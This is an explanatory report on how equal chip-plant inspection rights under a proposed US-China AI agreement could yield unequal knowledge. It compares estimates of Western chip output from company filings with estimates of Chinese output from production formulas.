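# Why equal chip-plant inspection rights can give the United States and China unequal information

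## What chip-plant inspection rights are and why equal rights may not mean equal knowledge

Chip-plant inspection rights are treaty provisions that would let foreign or international inspectors enter the factories where a state's AI chips are made and check how many are produced. No state holds such rights today, but they appear in proposals for an agreement, usually led by the United States and China, to limit the development of advanced AI. Advanced AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, so knowing how many chips a rival has would help a government judge whether the rival is keeping to a limit. The proposals apply the same rules to both countries, but the two may not learn the same amount from inspections, because that depends on what each already knows.

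### From silicon wafer to AI chip

An AI chip is assembled from parts made in several factories. The central part is the logic die, the processor that does the arithmetic. A plant called a fab prints dozens of copies of the die on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using lithography machines that project the circuit pattern with light. Many fabs belong to foundries, companies that make chips that other firms design. The industry measures a fab's activity in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a month. Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and the yield is the share that work.

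Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one finished chip, and some more are lost at this step. Testing and assembly into servers come last.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fab starts 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 dies, and that 70% of the dies work. That gives 42,000 good dies. If each finished chip uses two, there are enough for 21,000 chips, and a packaging yield of 95% leaves 19,950. But if memory makers have delivered enough stacks for only 15,000 chips, output after packaging losses is 14,250. An inspector who saw only the fab would overstate output by 40%.

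On the US side, few companies carry out these steps. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic dies, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Most AI chips are made with a family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM); the established makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC also does much of the packaging.

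Most of the chip production on the "US side" is outside the United States, so a treaty that opened only plants on American soil would show Chinese inspectors little of the supply they wanted to count. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and Washington. A similar agreement could work for chips, but Washington cannot offer equal inspection rights by itself.

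China's supply chain is younger and more domestic. Huawei and Cambricon design the best-known processors, SMIC is the main foundry, and Chinese packaging firms have developed the techniques for joining dies. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that by the end of September 2026 SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month, measured in eight-inch equivalents, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That figure covers everything the company makes, including simple controllers, so it does not show how many wafers carry AI processors. It is even harder for outsiders to establish who supplies China's HBM and in what quantities.

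### Why an agreement would need a count of chips

Chips differ in power, so a count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e): a chip's peak computing speed divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip. For a mixed stock, one multiplies the number of each type by its ratio and adds up the results:

total H100e = Σ (number of chips of type *i* × peak speed of type *i* ÷ peak speed of an H100)

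Ten thousand chips with 40% of an H100's speed therefore count as 4,000 H100e. Two stocks with the same H100e total may not be equally useful, because the unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, and the speed ratio can change with the number format used to measure it.

Such a total would help enforce the draft treaty, which would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. They therefore require every connected set of chips larger than 16 H100e to be in a declared site, one the state has listed for monitoring.

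The obvious worry is that a country could have an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies can look for one with national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching another state, such as satellites and signals interception. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100e is hard to hide and that agencies can probably find sites down to around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

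Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may escape detection and that better distributed training methods will let many small sites work as one large one, whereas the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Their scheme would first establish where the chips are at some starting date, then keep them under observation with cameras or tamper-resistant electronics.

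Production figures can help reveal hidden chips. Chips made, plus chips imported, minus chips exported or destroyed, should equal the chips in declared sites and the permitted small holdings. Suppose a country has made a million H100e, with no trade or scrapping, and inspectors find 950,000. The missing 50,000 could fill ten hidden sites of 5,000 each, all below the size that agencies can probably find. But outsiders can detect this shortfall only if they know how many chips the country made. If they know only that it made between 700,000 and 1.4 million, they can't tell from a count of 950,000 whether any are missing.

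### What the proposals would have inspectors do

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea. It lists ten methods of checking compliance, and fab inspection is one of three that need the host's consent. Inspectors would first identify the lithography machines, because a fab with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, can produce the latest generation of chips. They could then estimate the fab's maximum output from the number of machines and the floor area. They might also sample chips, perhaps midway through production, to check for any monitoring features the agreement requires. Visits could be periodic, or inspectors could stay on site.

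Checking a plant's machines gives inspectors only a ceiling on its capacity, which is less informative than a count of its output. The check also works better for TSMC than for SMIC. An analyst quoted by Global Times calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck for China. A Chinese plant may therefore make AI processors on older machines that also make ordinary chips, and the equipment list would not show which kind the plant was making. Wasil and colleagues say the main way to cheat is to conceal manufacturing capability, which means keeping a plant off the list.

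Scher and Thiergart give chip plants a smaller role. Monitoring the plants is one way to get the first count, and the alternative is self-reporting combined with physical inspection.

Article VI of the draft treaty is the most developed of these texts. An international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might be making AI chips. Monitoring would start at fabrication and cover logic dies, HBM, packaging, testing and assembly, so it would detect the memory shortage in the example above. It would follow each new chip until the chip is installed at a declared site. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would stop until the inspectorate accepts the arrangements. A council, with the United States and China as its first members, could also cap annual production so that nobody could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race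 ahead.

The article leaves much of the practical difficulty to annexes that do not exist yet, which would define an AI chip and a production facility and set out the monitoring methods. For precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a relevant missile. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to inspect, since the outside of a chip reveals little about its function. Size is also a problem, because a box of processors can leave a plant without the large truck a missile needs.

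### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China are nowhere near agreeing on chip-plant inspections. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. Days later, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the announcement did not define what would count as an incident.

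Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned AI chips. Back in Washington, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

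Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting includes it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work. VOA also reported that the incident channel was still not operating in the days before Shenzhen and that officials were relying on direct contact.

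As of 3 December 2026, there is no known press report of either government raising chip counts or plant inspections in these talks. The American position leaves little room for them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September announcement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and an international inspectorate inside chip plants would be a clear example of such governance. Researchers are still working on the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on checking AI commitments.

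### Three things that "equal" can mean

Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Article VI and its commentary discuss what happens if the two sides start with unequal knowledge. Scher and Thiergart frame their problem symmetrically, asking how Washington and Beijing would each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. The commentary on Article VI calls monitoring feasible because the supply chain is narrow. It cites Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the big memory makers as evidence, and mentions China's own supply chain only in passing, as a caveat. The case for feasibility therefore relies on the production that outsiders can already see best, although a count would be most informative for China's own chain.

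The argument tested here is that equal inspection rights would give the United States more new information than China. Nvidia and TSMC publish accounts, and anyone, including the Chinese government, can use filings like these to estimate Western output of AI chips. Much of China's production leaves no comparable public record. If both governments had the same right to visit the same kinds of plant, the United States would replace a rough estimate with something close to a count, while China would confirm a number it already roughly knew.

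"Equal" can mean three different things. Equal rights means both sides get the same number of visits to the same kinds of plant, with the same instruments and access to the same records. Equal gains means inspection reduces each side's uncertainty by the same amount. Equal final knowledge means both sides end up equally sure of the other's output, however they got there.

A hypothetical case shows how equal inspection rights can leave the two sides with unequal knowledge. Each side has a 90% interval, the range that its estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. We can express the width of each interval as the ratio of its top to its bottom.

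| | Beijing's range for US-side output | Washington's range for Chinese output | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspections | 1.2 times | 4 times | Nothing |
| Same access for both | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | Rights and final knowledge |
| Less access for Washington | 1.1 times | 2 times | Gains |

In the last row, each side has halved its uncertainty on a multiplicative scale. One side's fell from a factor of four to a factor of two, since 2 × 2 = 4, and the other's fell from a factor of about 1.2 to a factor of 1.1, since 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.2.

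Beijing has the same access in both schemes, and only Washington's differs. To equalise the gains, negotiators would have to give Washington less access than Beijing, and Washington would still end up less certain. When the two sides start with different amounts of knowledge, no scheme can give them both equal gains and equal final knowledge, because each side ends with what it knew at the start plus what it gained.

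The middle row is also a simplified case. If Chinese inspectors can visit every plant that matters while some Chinese plants stay undeclared, Washington could learn more from identical rights than Beijing does and still end up knowing less. Washington's relative gain could also be smaller than the argument implies. American intelligence may know more about Chinese fabs than published estimates show, which would leave Washington less to learn. Beijing may also distrust figures from American filings enough to value seeing the plants for itself.

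## How Western AI chip output is worked out from company filings

Western chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but outsiders can estimate the number by dividing a company's quarterly AI chip revenue by the approximate price of a chip. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, along with China's Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the computing power in the database, and Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia figures than in any others.

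### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts with revenue from Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips but not its gaming or self-driving products. Nvidia splits this revenue into compute and networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion of $131.4 billion in the next nine months. A little of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts only 95–99% of it as hardware.

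The next step is to split compute revenue by type of chip. Nvidia's accounts do not consistently give this split, but its executives describe the mix when they present results. The H100 belongs to a generation called Hopper. The next generation is Blackwell, whose main chips are the B200 and the later, more expensive B300. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, and said a quarter later that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue. Outsiders can use remarks like these to assign most of the revenue to a generation, but the remarks are less helpful for splitting it between chips within a generation. Nvidia reports the H100 together with the H200, a version with more memory, so Epoch AI has to model the changeover between the two.

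Price is the weakest input, because Nvidia publishes no current price list. Epoch AI collects prices from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Blackwell chips are hard to price individually because most buyers get them in racks of 72, which also contain ordinary processors and networking equipment. Analysts' estimates for a B200 rack run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or about $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Some of that money counts as networking revenue or goes to other suppliers, so Epoch AI uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 per B200, a choice it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

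For example, dividing $11 billion by $37,000, the middle of the price range, gives about 297,000 Blackwell chips for one Nvidia quarter. That quarter ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, so 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024. If sales were steady, about 212,000 of the chips belong to 2024. Epoch AI's table has 201,000, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000. Our figure is higher partly because it includes software and cloud revenue.

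Repeating this for each quarter gives the whole Blackwell line up to 26 October 2025:

| Period | B200 | B300 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 201,000 | 0 | 201,000 |
| January–March 2025 | 521,000 | 0 | 521,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 436,000 | 215,000 | 651,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 347,000 | 541,000 | 888,000 |
| 1–26 October 2025 | 97,000 | 180,000 | 277,000 |
| Total | 1.60 million | 0.94 million | 2.54 million |

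### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Huang gave unusually direct figures, saying that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. His slide listed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia had begun counting the two dies in each package as separate processors. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few.

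The Hopper estimate's agreement with Nvidia's figure is weak evidence that the method works, and Blackwell is the better test. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia appeared to have sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions until the total was almost back where it had been.

Rounding does not explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which would not be rounded up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, missed sales of cheaper versions, or set its Blackwell prices too high. Misassigned revenue would explain less than half of the 460,000 missing Blackwells. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers, at roughly $28,000 each, represent about $8.4 billion, which would buy some 214,000 Blackwells at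 the model's average price of $39,000. If all the error were in the Blackwell price, the true average would be about $33,000.

The error therefore probably comes from the estimated inputs, mix and price, rather than from the reported revenue. Such errors don't average out over time, because a price that is 15% too high in one quarter is likely to be too high in the next. The table's intervals also suggest that the errors persist. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range of 2.17 million to 2.97 million Blackwells. This is about the widest range the table can support, because it assumes that every quarter was wrong in the same direction, yet Nvidia's figure of 3 million still lies just outside it. One miss doesn't show that all the intervals are too narrow, but a Chinese analyst would be wise to widen the Nvidia ones a little.

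The method is more accurate for totals. The model estimates 6.84 million chips across the two generations, about 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents (H100e), because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s. The model's estimate is then 10.7 million H100e, 7% or 8% below the 11.6 million from Nvidia's figures.

### A second route through the suppliers

Nvidia's suppliers publish accounts too. A separate Epoch AI dataset estimates how much advanced wafer production, packaging and HBM the four largest American AI chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

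TSMC reports its wafer revenue by process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At an estimated $20,000 per wafer, Epoch AI calculates that this is about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Epoch AI's estimates for the other quarters of 2025 were also higher than SemiAnalysis's, by 4% to 13%.

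Wafer supply is a poor guide to AI chip output, however. The four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. AI chip output could have been double the estimate without exceeding the supply of wafers.

Packaging is a much tighter constraint. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports, which put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. (Packaging plants also count in wafers, because they mount the dies and memory on a wafer-sized base and then cut it up.) A straight line between the midpoints gives about 645,000 packaging wafers for 2025. The number that a given batch of chips needs is:

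packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

To illustrate with invented numbers, if 16 packages fitted on a wafer and 95% of them worked, a million chips would need about 66,000 wafers. Using its actual estimates for each chip, Epoch AI finds that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025. A similar calculation in dollars puts their share of the $35 billion HBM market at about 90%.

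The chip numbers in the formula come mostly from the revenue model, so this is more a consistency test than a second count. It checks whether the factories could have supplied the chips that the revenue implies. They could, but with little capacity to spare. If the four firms had made over 15% more chips of every kind, they would have needed more packaging capacity than TSMC had. A large hidden Western output would therefore have been hard to package, which is useful for Beijing to know.

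The test is too loose to catch an error like the one on Blackwell. Suppose all of Nvidia's 2025 packaging, about 377,000 wafers, had gone to Blackwell. Raising the Blackwell count by 18%, from 2.54 million to 3 million, would have lifted the four firms' use from about 560,000 wafers to about 630,000, which is still below capacity.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's, except for Google. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of the 2025 HBM market at 68%, and Epoch AI put it at 69%. For 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers for Broadcom, the firm that has Google's chips made, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google. JP Morgan's figure may include chips for Broadcom's other customers. The analysts do not always publish their methods and may draw on the same company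 reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

Company accounts can also show how many chips went unsold. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by its estimate of what each chip cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave.

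All of these methods work better over a year than over a quarter. Wafers, memory and packaging enter the process weeks before the finished chip goes on sale, so a wrong guess about the delay puts output in the wrong quarter. Epoch AI advises that annual totals are more reliable, which would suit the draft treaty's annual production cap.

### How much of Western output is "already known"

According to Epoch AI, the designers in its database sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2025, and about 20 million since its records began. The two Chinese firms account for only a small part of this. Designers outside the database, such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock. The approximate size of Western output is therefore public, though how precisely it is known varies by company.

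Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not publish how many it has. Epoch AI estimates the number from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles part of the design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and the company said that custom processors made up around 65% of such revenue, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It could calculate Google's share more firmly for 2024 by subtracting what Meta had paid Broadcom, which was public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

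The price of a TPU is unknown, so Epoch AI estimates what the chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. If the margin is 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Plausible margins run from 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. The same revenue implies 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

Epoch AI infers the mix of TPU versions largely from conversations with experts. When it revised its assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%, according to its changelog. For the newest version, the TPU v7, its 90% interval for the third quarter of 2025 ran from 24,000 to 78,000 chips.

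Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips. It first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based on satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements about them and guesses about what share of all Trainiums they held. In a note to its January 2026 table, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The first estimate had been about 1.8 times that number. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it has too little evidence to model it.

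Western output is therefore less well known than the argument for unequal gains tends to assume. In the hand calculation, the top of the B200 interval is 1.4 times the bottom, and Epoch AI reports that most of its intervals span a factor of about two. The hypothetical case in the previous section gave Beijing a range spanning a factor of only 1.2. Errors on different chips can partly cancel, so the range for total Western output should be narrower than for most single products. But some of the errors are shared, and a single disclosure has changed the estimate for a major product line by almost half. Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it makes and sells, although the Chinese company Cambricon does so in its annual report.

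Nvidia's own figures may also become harder to use. NVIDIA's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) splits $89 billion of data-centre revenue by customer, into $49 billion from the largest cloud companies and $40 billion from everyone else. In her prepared remarks on the August call, the finance chief, Colette Kress, gave a growth rate for networking but no dollar figure. Counting chips requires a split by product, and Nvidia's range of products is widening. It now sells server processors separately, has begun making a chip designed by the start-up Groq, and expects its new Rubin generation to bring in about 20% of the next quarter's data-centre revenue. Rising memory costs are also pushing up its prices. It has also begun to take a share of some smaller cloud companies' rental income, which will add to revenue without adding any chips.

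Companies can partly choose how much detail they publish. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) notes that Nvidia has merged four of its smaller business lines, including gaming, into one. That merger did not make estimates of AI chip output less accurate, but a similar one within the data-centre division would.

A bigger limitation is that revenue measures sales, while an agreement would need a count of chips produced. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A count based on sales would have missed these chips, even though they were ready to use. Epoch AI can estimate unsold chips from the value of Nvidia's inventory, though Nvidia does not publish what that inventory consists of. The inventory was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026 and $32 billion by August.

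Company filings also don't show where chips go. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only ownership, and the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) can only narrow Google DeepMind's use to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Many chips also reach buyers through server makers and other intermediaries, and a smuggled chip can look like an ordinary sale. Filings can therefore help inspectors estimate total supply, but they show almost nothing about how much of it is in declared sites.

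### Whether Beijing should believe American accounts

A Chinese official could object that these filings come from American companies, which Washington might press to leave information out.

There are good reasons to trust the accounts anyway. Outside auditors check them every year, and a company that misleads its investors risks lawsuits and prosecution. Companies also have a commercial reason not to hide sales, since doing so would make them look smaller and probably lower their share price.

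False figures would also have to match other companies' books. Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending, and many of those customers are also listed companies. Microsoft and Meta, which both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, had capital spending of about $110 billion and $72 billion respectively in 2025. To conceal a large share of Nvidia's output, the US government would need these customers, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers to falsify their accounts consistently.

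Epoch AI's attempt at this kind of matching shows how loose it is. Analysts had estimated that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. The comparison could improve a guess but not confirm it, because buyers seldom disclose what they spend on Nvidia chips. This kind of matching would expose a huge gap in the accounts but miss a diversion of a few percent.

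The audit has a similar limit, since auditors examine revenue in dollars, and converting dollars to chips takes several more steps. The chip mix comes from executives' remarks, and the count of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells came from a presentation slide. NVIDIA began its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) by warning that its forward-looking statements might prove wrong and referring listeners to its filed reports. The warning doesn't cover past sales, but Beijing still has reason to trust the filed revenue more than the remarks, and the remarks more than any estimate of price.

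An honest chip count can still mislead readers who don't know what the company counts as one chip. Nvidia announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million of its GPUs (graphics processing units), Nvidia's term for its AI chips. If Nvidia counted two GPUs per package, as it did on Huang's slide, the number of packages is closer to 1 million.

The hardest objection to answer is that American institutions enforce all of these safeguards. China may suspect that the US government would protect a company that left a secret military order out of its public accounts, and no filing could prove otherwise. An agreement would also strengthen the motive for hiding chips. Today Nvidia wants investors to know how much it sells, and no treaty limits the total. A cap would give the US government a reason to keep some production secret, so years of accurate filings before the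 agreement would be only partial evidence that later filings were accurate.

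## How Chinese AI chip output is estimated

For most Chinese AI chips, analysts estimate how much silicon enters the factory and calculate how many chips should come out. They can't divide revenue by price because Huawei, the largest designer, publishes neither its AI chip revenue nor the number of chips it makes. Huawei's Ascend processors, chiefly the 910B and the newer 910C, provide most of the AI computing power that China produces for itself.

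### The production formula

For any month, the calculation is:

AI chips = wafer starts × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a ceiling on the result:

memory ceiling = HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Output is the smaller of the two numbers.

The chip's design fixes some of these terms, and anyone who buys a chip and takes it apart can find them. Die size determines how many dies fit on a wafer. The 910C joins two dies, according to MEXC News' repost of a Bloomberg report, *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculate that 13 million memory stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

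Opening a chip can also reveal who made its parts. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei's top AI chips contained components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. But analysts cannot tell from a few chips what share of a year's output has foreign parts.

Wafer starts are harder to establish. SMIC makes Huawei's processors, but its published capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month covers all its products. That equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for advanced chips, which have 2.25 times the area. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes (7 nanometres and below) at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and call this conservative. Those processes account for only about a tenth of SMIC's published capacity.

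Other estimates of advanced capacity are lower. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article that relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives about 30,000 advanced wafers a month for all Chinese chipmakers in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants a five-fold increase to 100,000, which implies it is starting from 20,000. The estimates differ partly because "advanced" can include processes up to 22 nanometres, and partly because capacity at the end of a year of expansion is higher than the year's average. Even so, the first term in the formula is uncertain by a factor of about two.

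Equipment sales offer one way to check Chinese AI chip output. Many key Japanese toolmakers earn well over 40% of their revenue in China, Patel and colleagues report, and Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. The tools are harder to track after they are sold. Huawei buys through a growing set of shell companies, and Chinese firms stockpile machines before new export controls take effect. One common model of lithography machine can print both 7-nanometre chips and simpler ones. Satellite images can show a new fab's floor area, but not which chips it makes.

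The share of wafers given to AI chips is a business decision known only to SMIC and its customers. The same production lines also make Huawei's phone processors. Small phone dies are more likely to work than large Ascend dies, so phones have been the better business, and Patel and colleagues think Ascend gets a relatively low share of the wafers. They warn that the share could change quickly and calculate output for several possible shares.

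Yields are also company secrets. Patel and colleagues deliberately assume low yields. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does on equivalent processes, and Bloomberg's sources called Chinese yields disappointing. These reports indicate that yields are low but don't include a figure that can be used in the formula.

### How modest errors multiply

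Suppose that SMIC starts 45,000 advanced wafers a month and gives a tenth of them to the 910C. Assume also, purely for illustration, that 80 dies fit on a wafer, half of them work, and 80% of chips survive packaging. Then:

45,000 × 10% × 80 × 50% ÷ 2 × 80% = 72,000 chips a month

An output of 72,000 chips a month is about 860,000 a year. If the true values of wafer starts, AI share, die yield and packaging yield are all a fifth lower than estimated, output is 72,000 × 0.8⁴, or about 29,000 chips a month. If all four are a fifth higher, output is about 149,000 a month, roughly five times the low figure.

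That is the worst case, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each 20% range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the combined 90% interval spans a factor of about 2.25. But the errors may well be linked. An analyst who overrates SMIC's process will overestimate the die yield, and may then overestimate the AI share too, because better yields make large dies more attractive to produce.

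If memory is scarce, however, none of this affects the number of finished chips. With 2 million HBM stacks a year and eight stacks per chip, only 250,000 chips could enter packaging, and 200,000 would come out at the same 80% yield. Even the lowest estimate above, about 350,000 a year, is well above that limit.

### Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later Patel and colleagues estimated the year's shipments at 805,000. In December *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 400,000 chips in one scenario and 800,000 in another. The table lists these with other figures, including those for 2026.

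| Estimate | Date | 2025 | 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 2025: all Ascends shipped; 2026: 910Cs, using Chinese memory only |
| Bloomberg, via MEXC News | 2025 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 910C only |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Scenario for Huawei |
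| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Scenario for Huawei |
| Bernstein, via Epoch AI | Undated | 700,000 | None | 910B and 910C, 350,000 each |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | None | Synthesis of other estimates |
| Wall Street Journal, via 聯合新聞網 | July 2026 | About 750,000 | 1.5 million | All Huawei AI chips |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 excludes the 910B and is close to Bernstein's 350,000 for the 910C alone. McGuire also attributes a 2025 figure of 200,000–300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, but the firm's September article gives 805,000. The lower range resembles the firm's forecast for 2026. So McGuire's high case, which he describes as double the highest public estimate, nearly matches a forecast SemiAnalysis had already published.

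The scope of the Commerce Department's estimate is less clear, and accounts of Kessler's remark vary. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, wrote that China could produce at most that many. McGuire treats the figure as a forecast for all Chinese AI chips, while Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

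Epoch AI's reading is plausible because Huawei had a large stock of foreign dies. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, and both the 910B and the 910C can use them. The House Select Committee on China says Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. Analysts have to add dies drawn from this stock to the good dies in the production formula, regardless of how many SMIC makes.

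The stock was big enough to supply every chip Huawei shipped. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 600,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 700,000 910Cs, which use two, for a total of about 2 million dies. Even if packaging had ruined three chips in ten, 2.9 million TSMC dies would have been enough. Kessler could therefore be right that Huawei's Chinese suppliers could support only 200,000 chips while SemiAnalysis is right that Huawei shipped 805,000.

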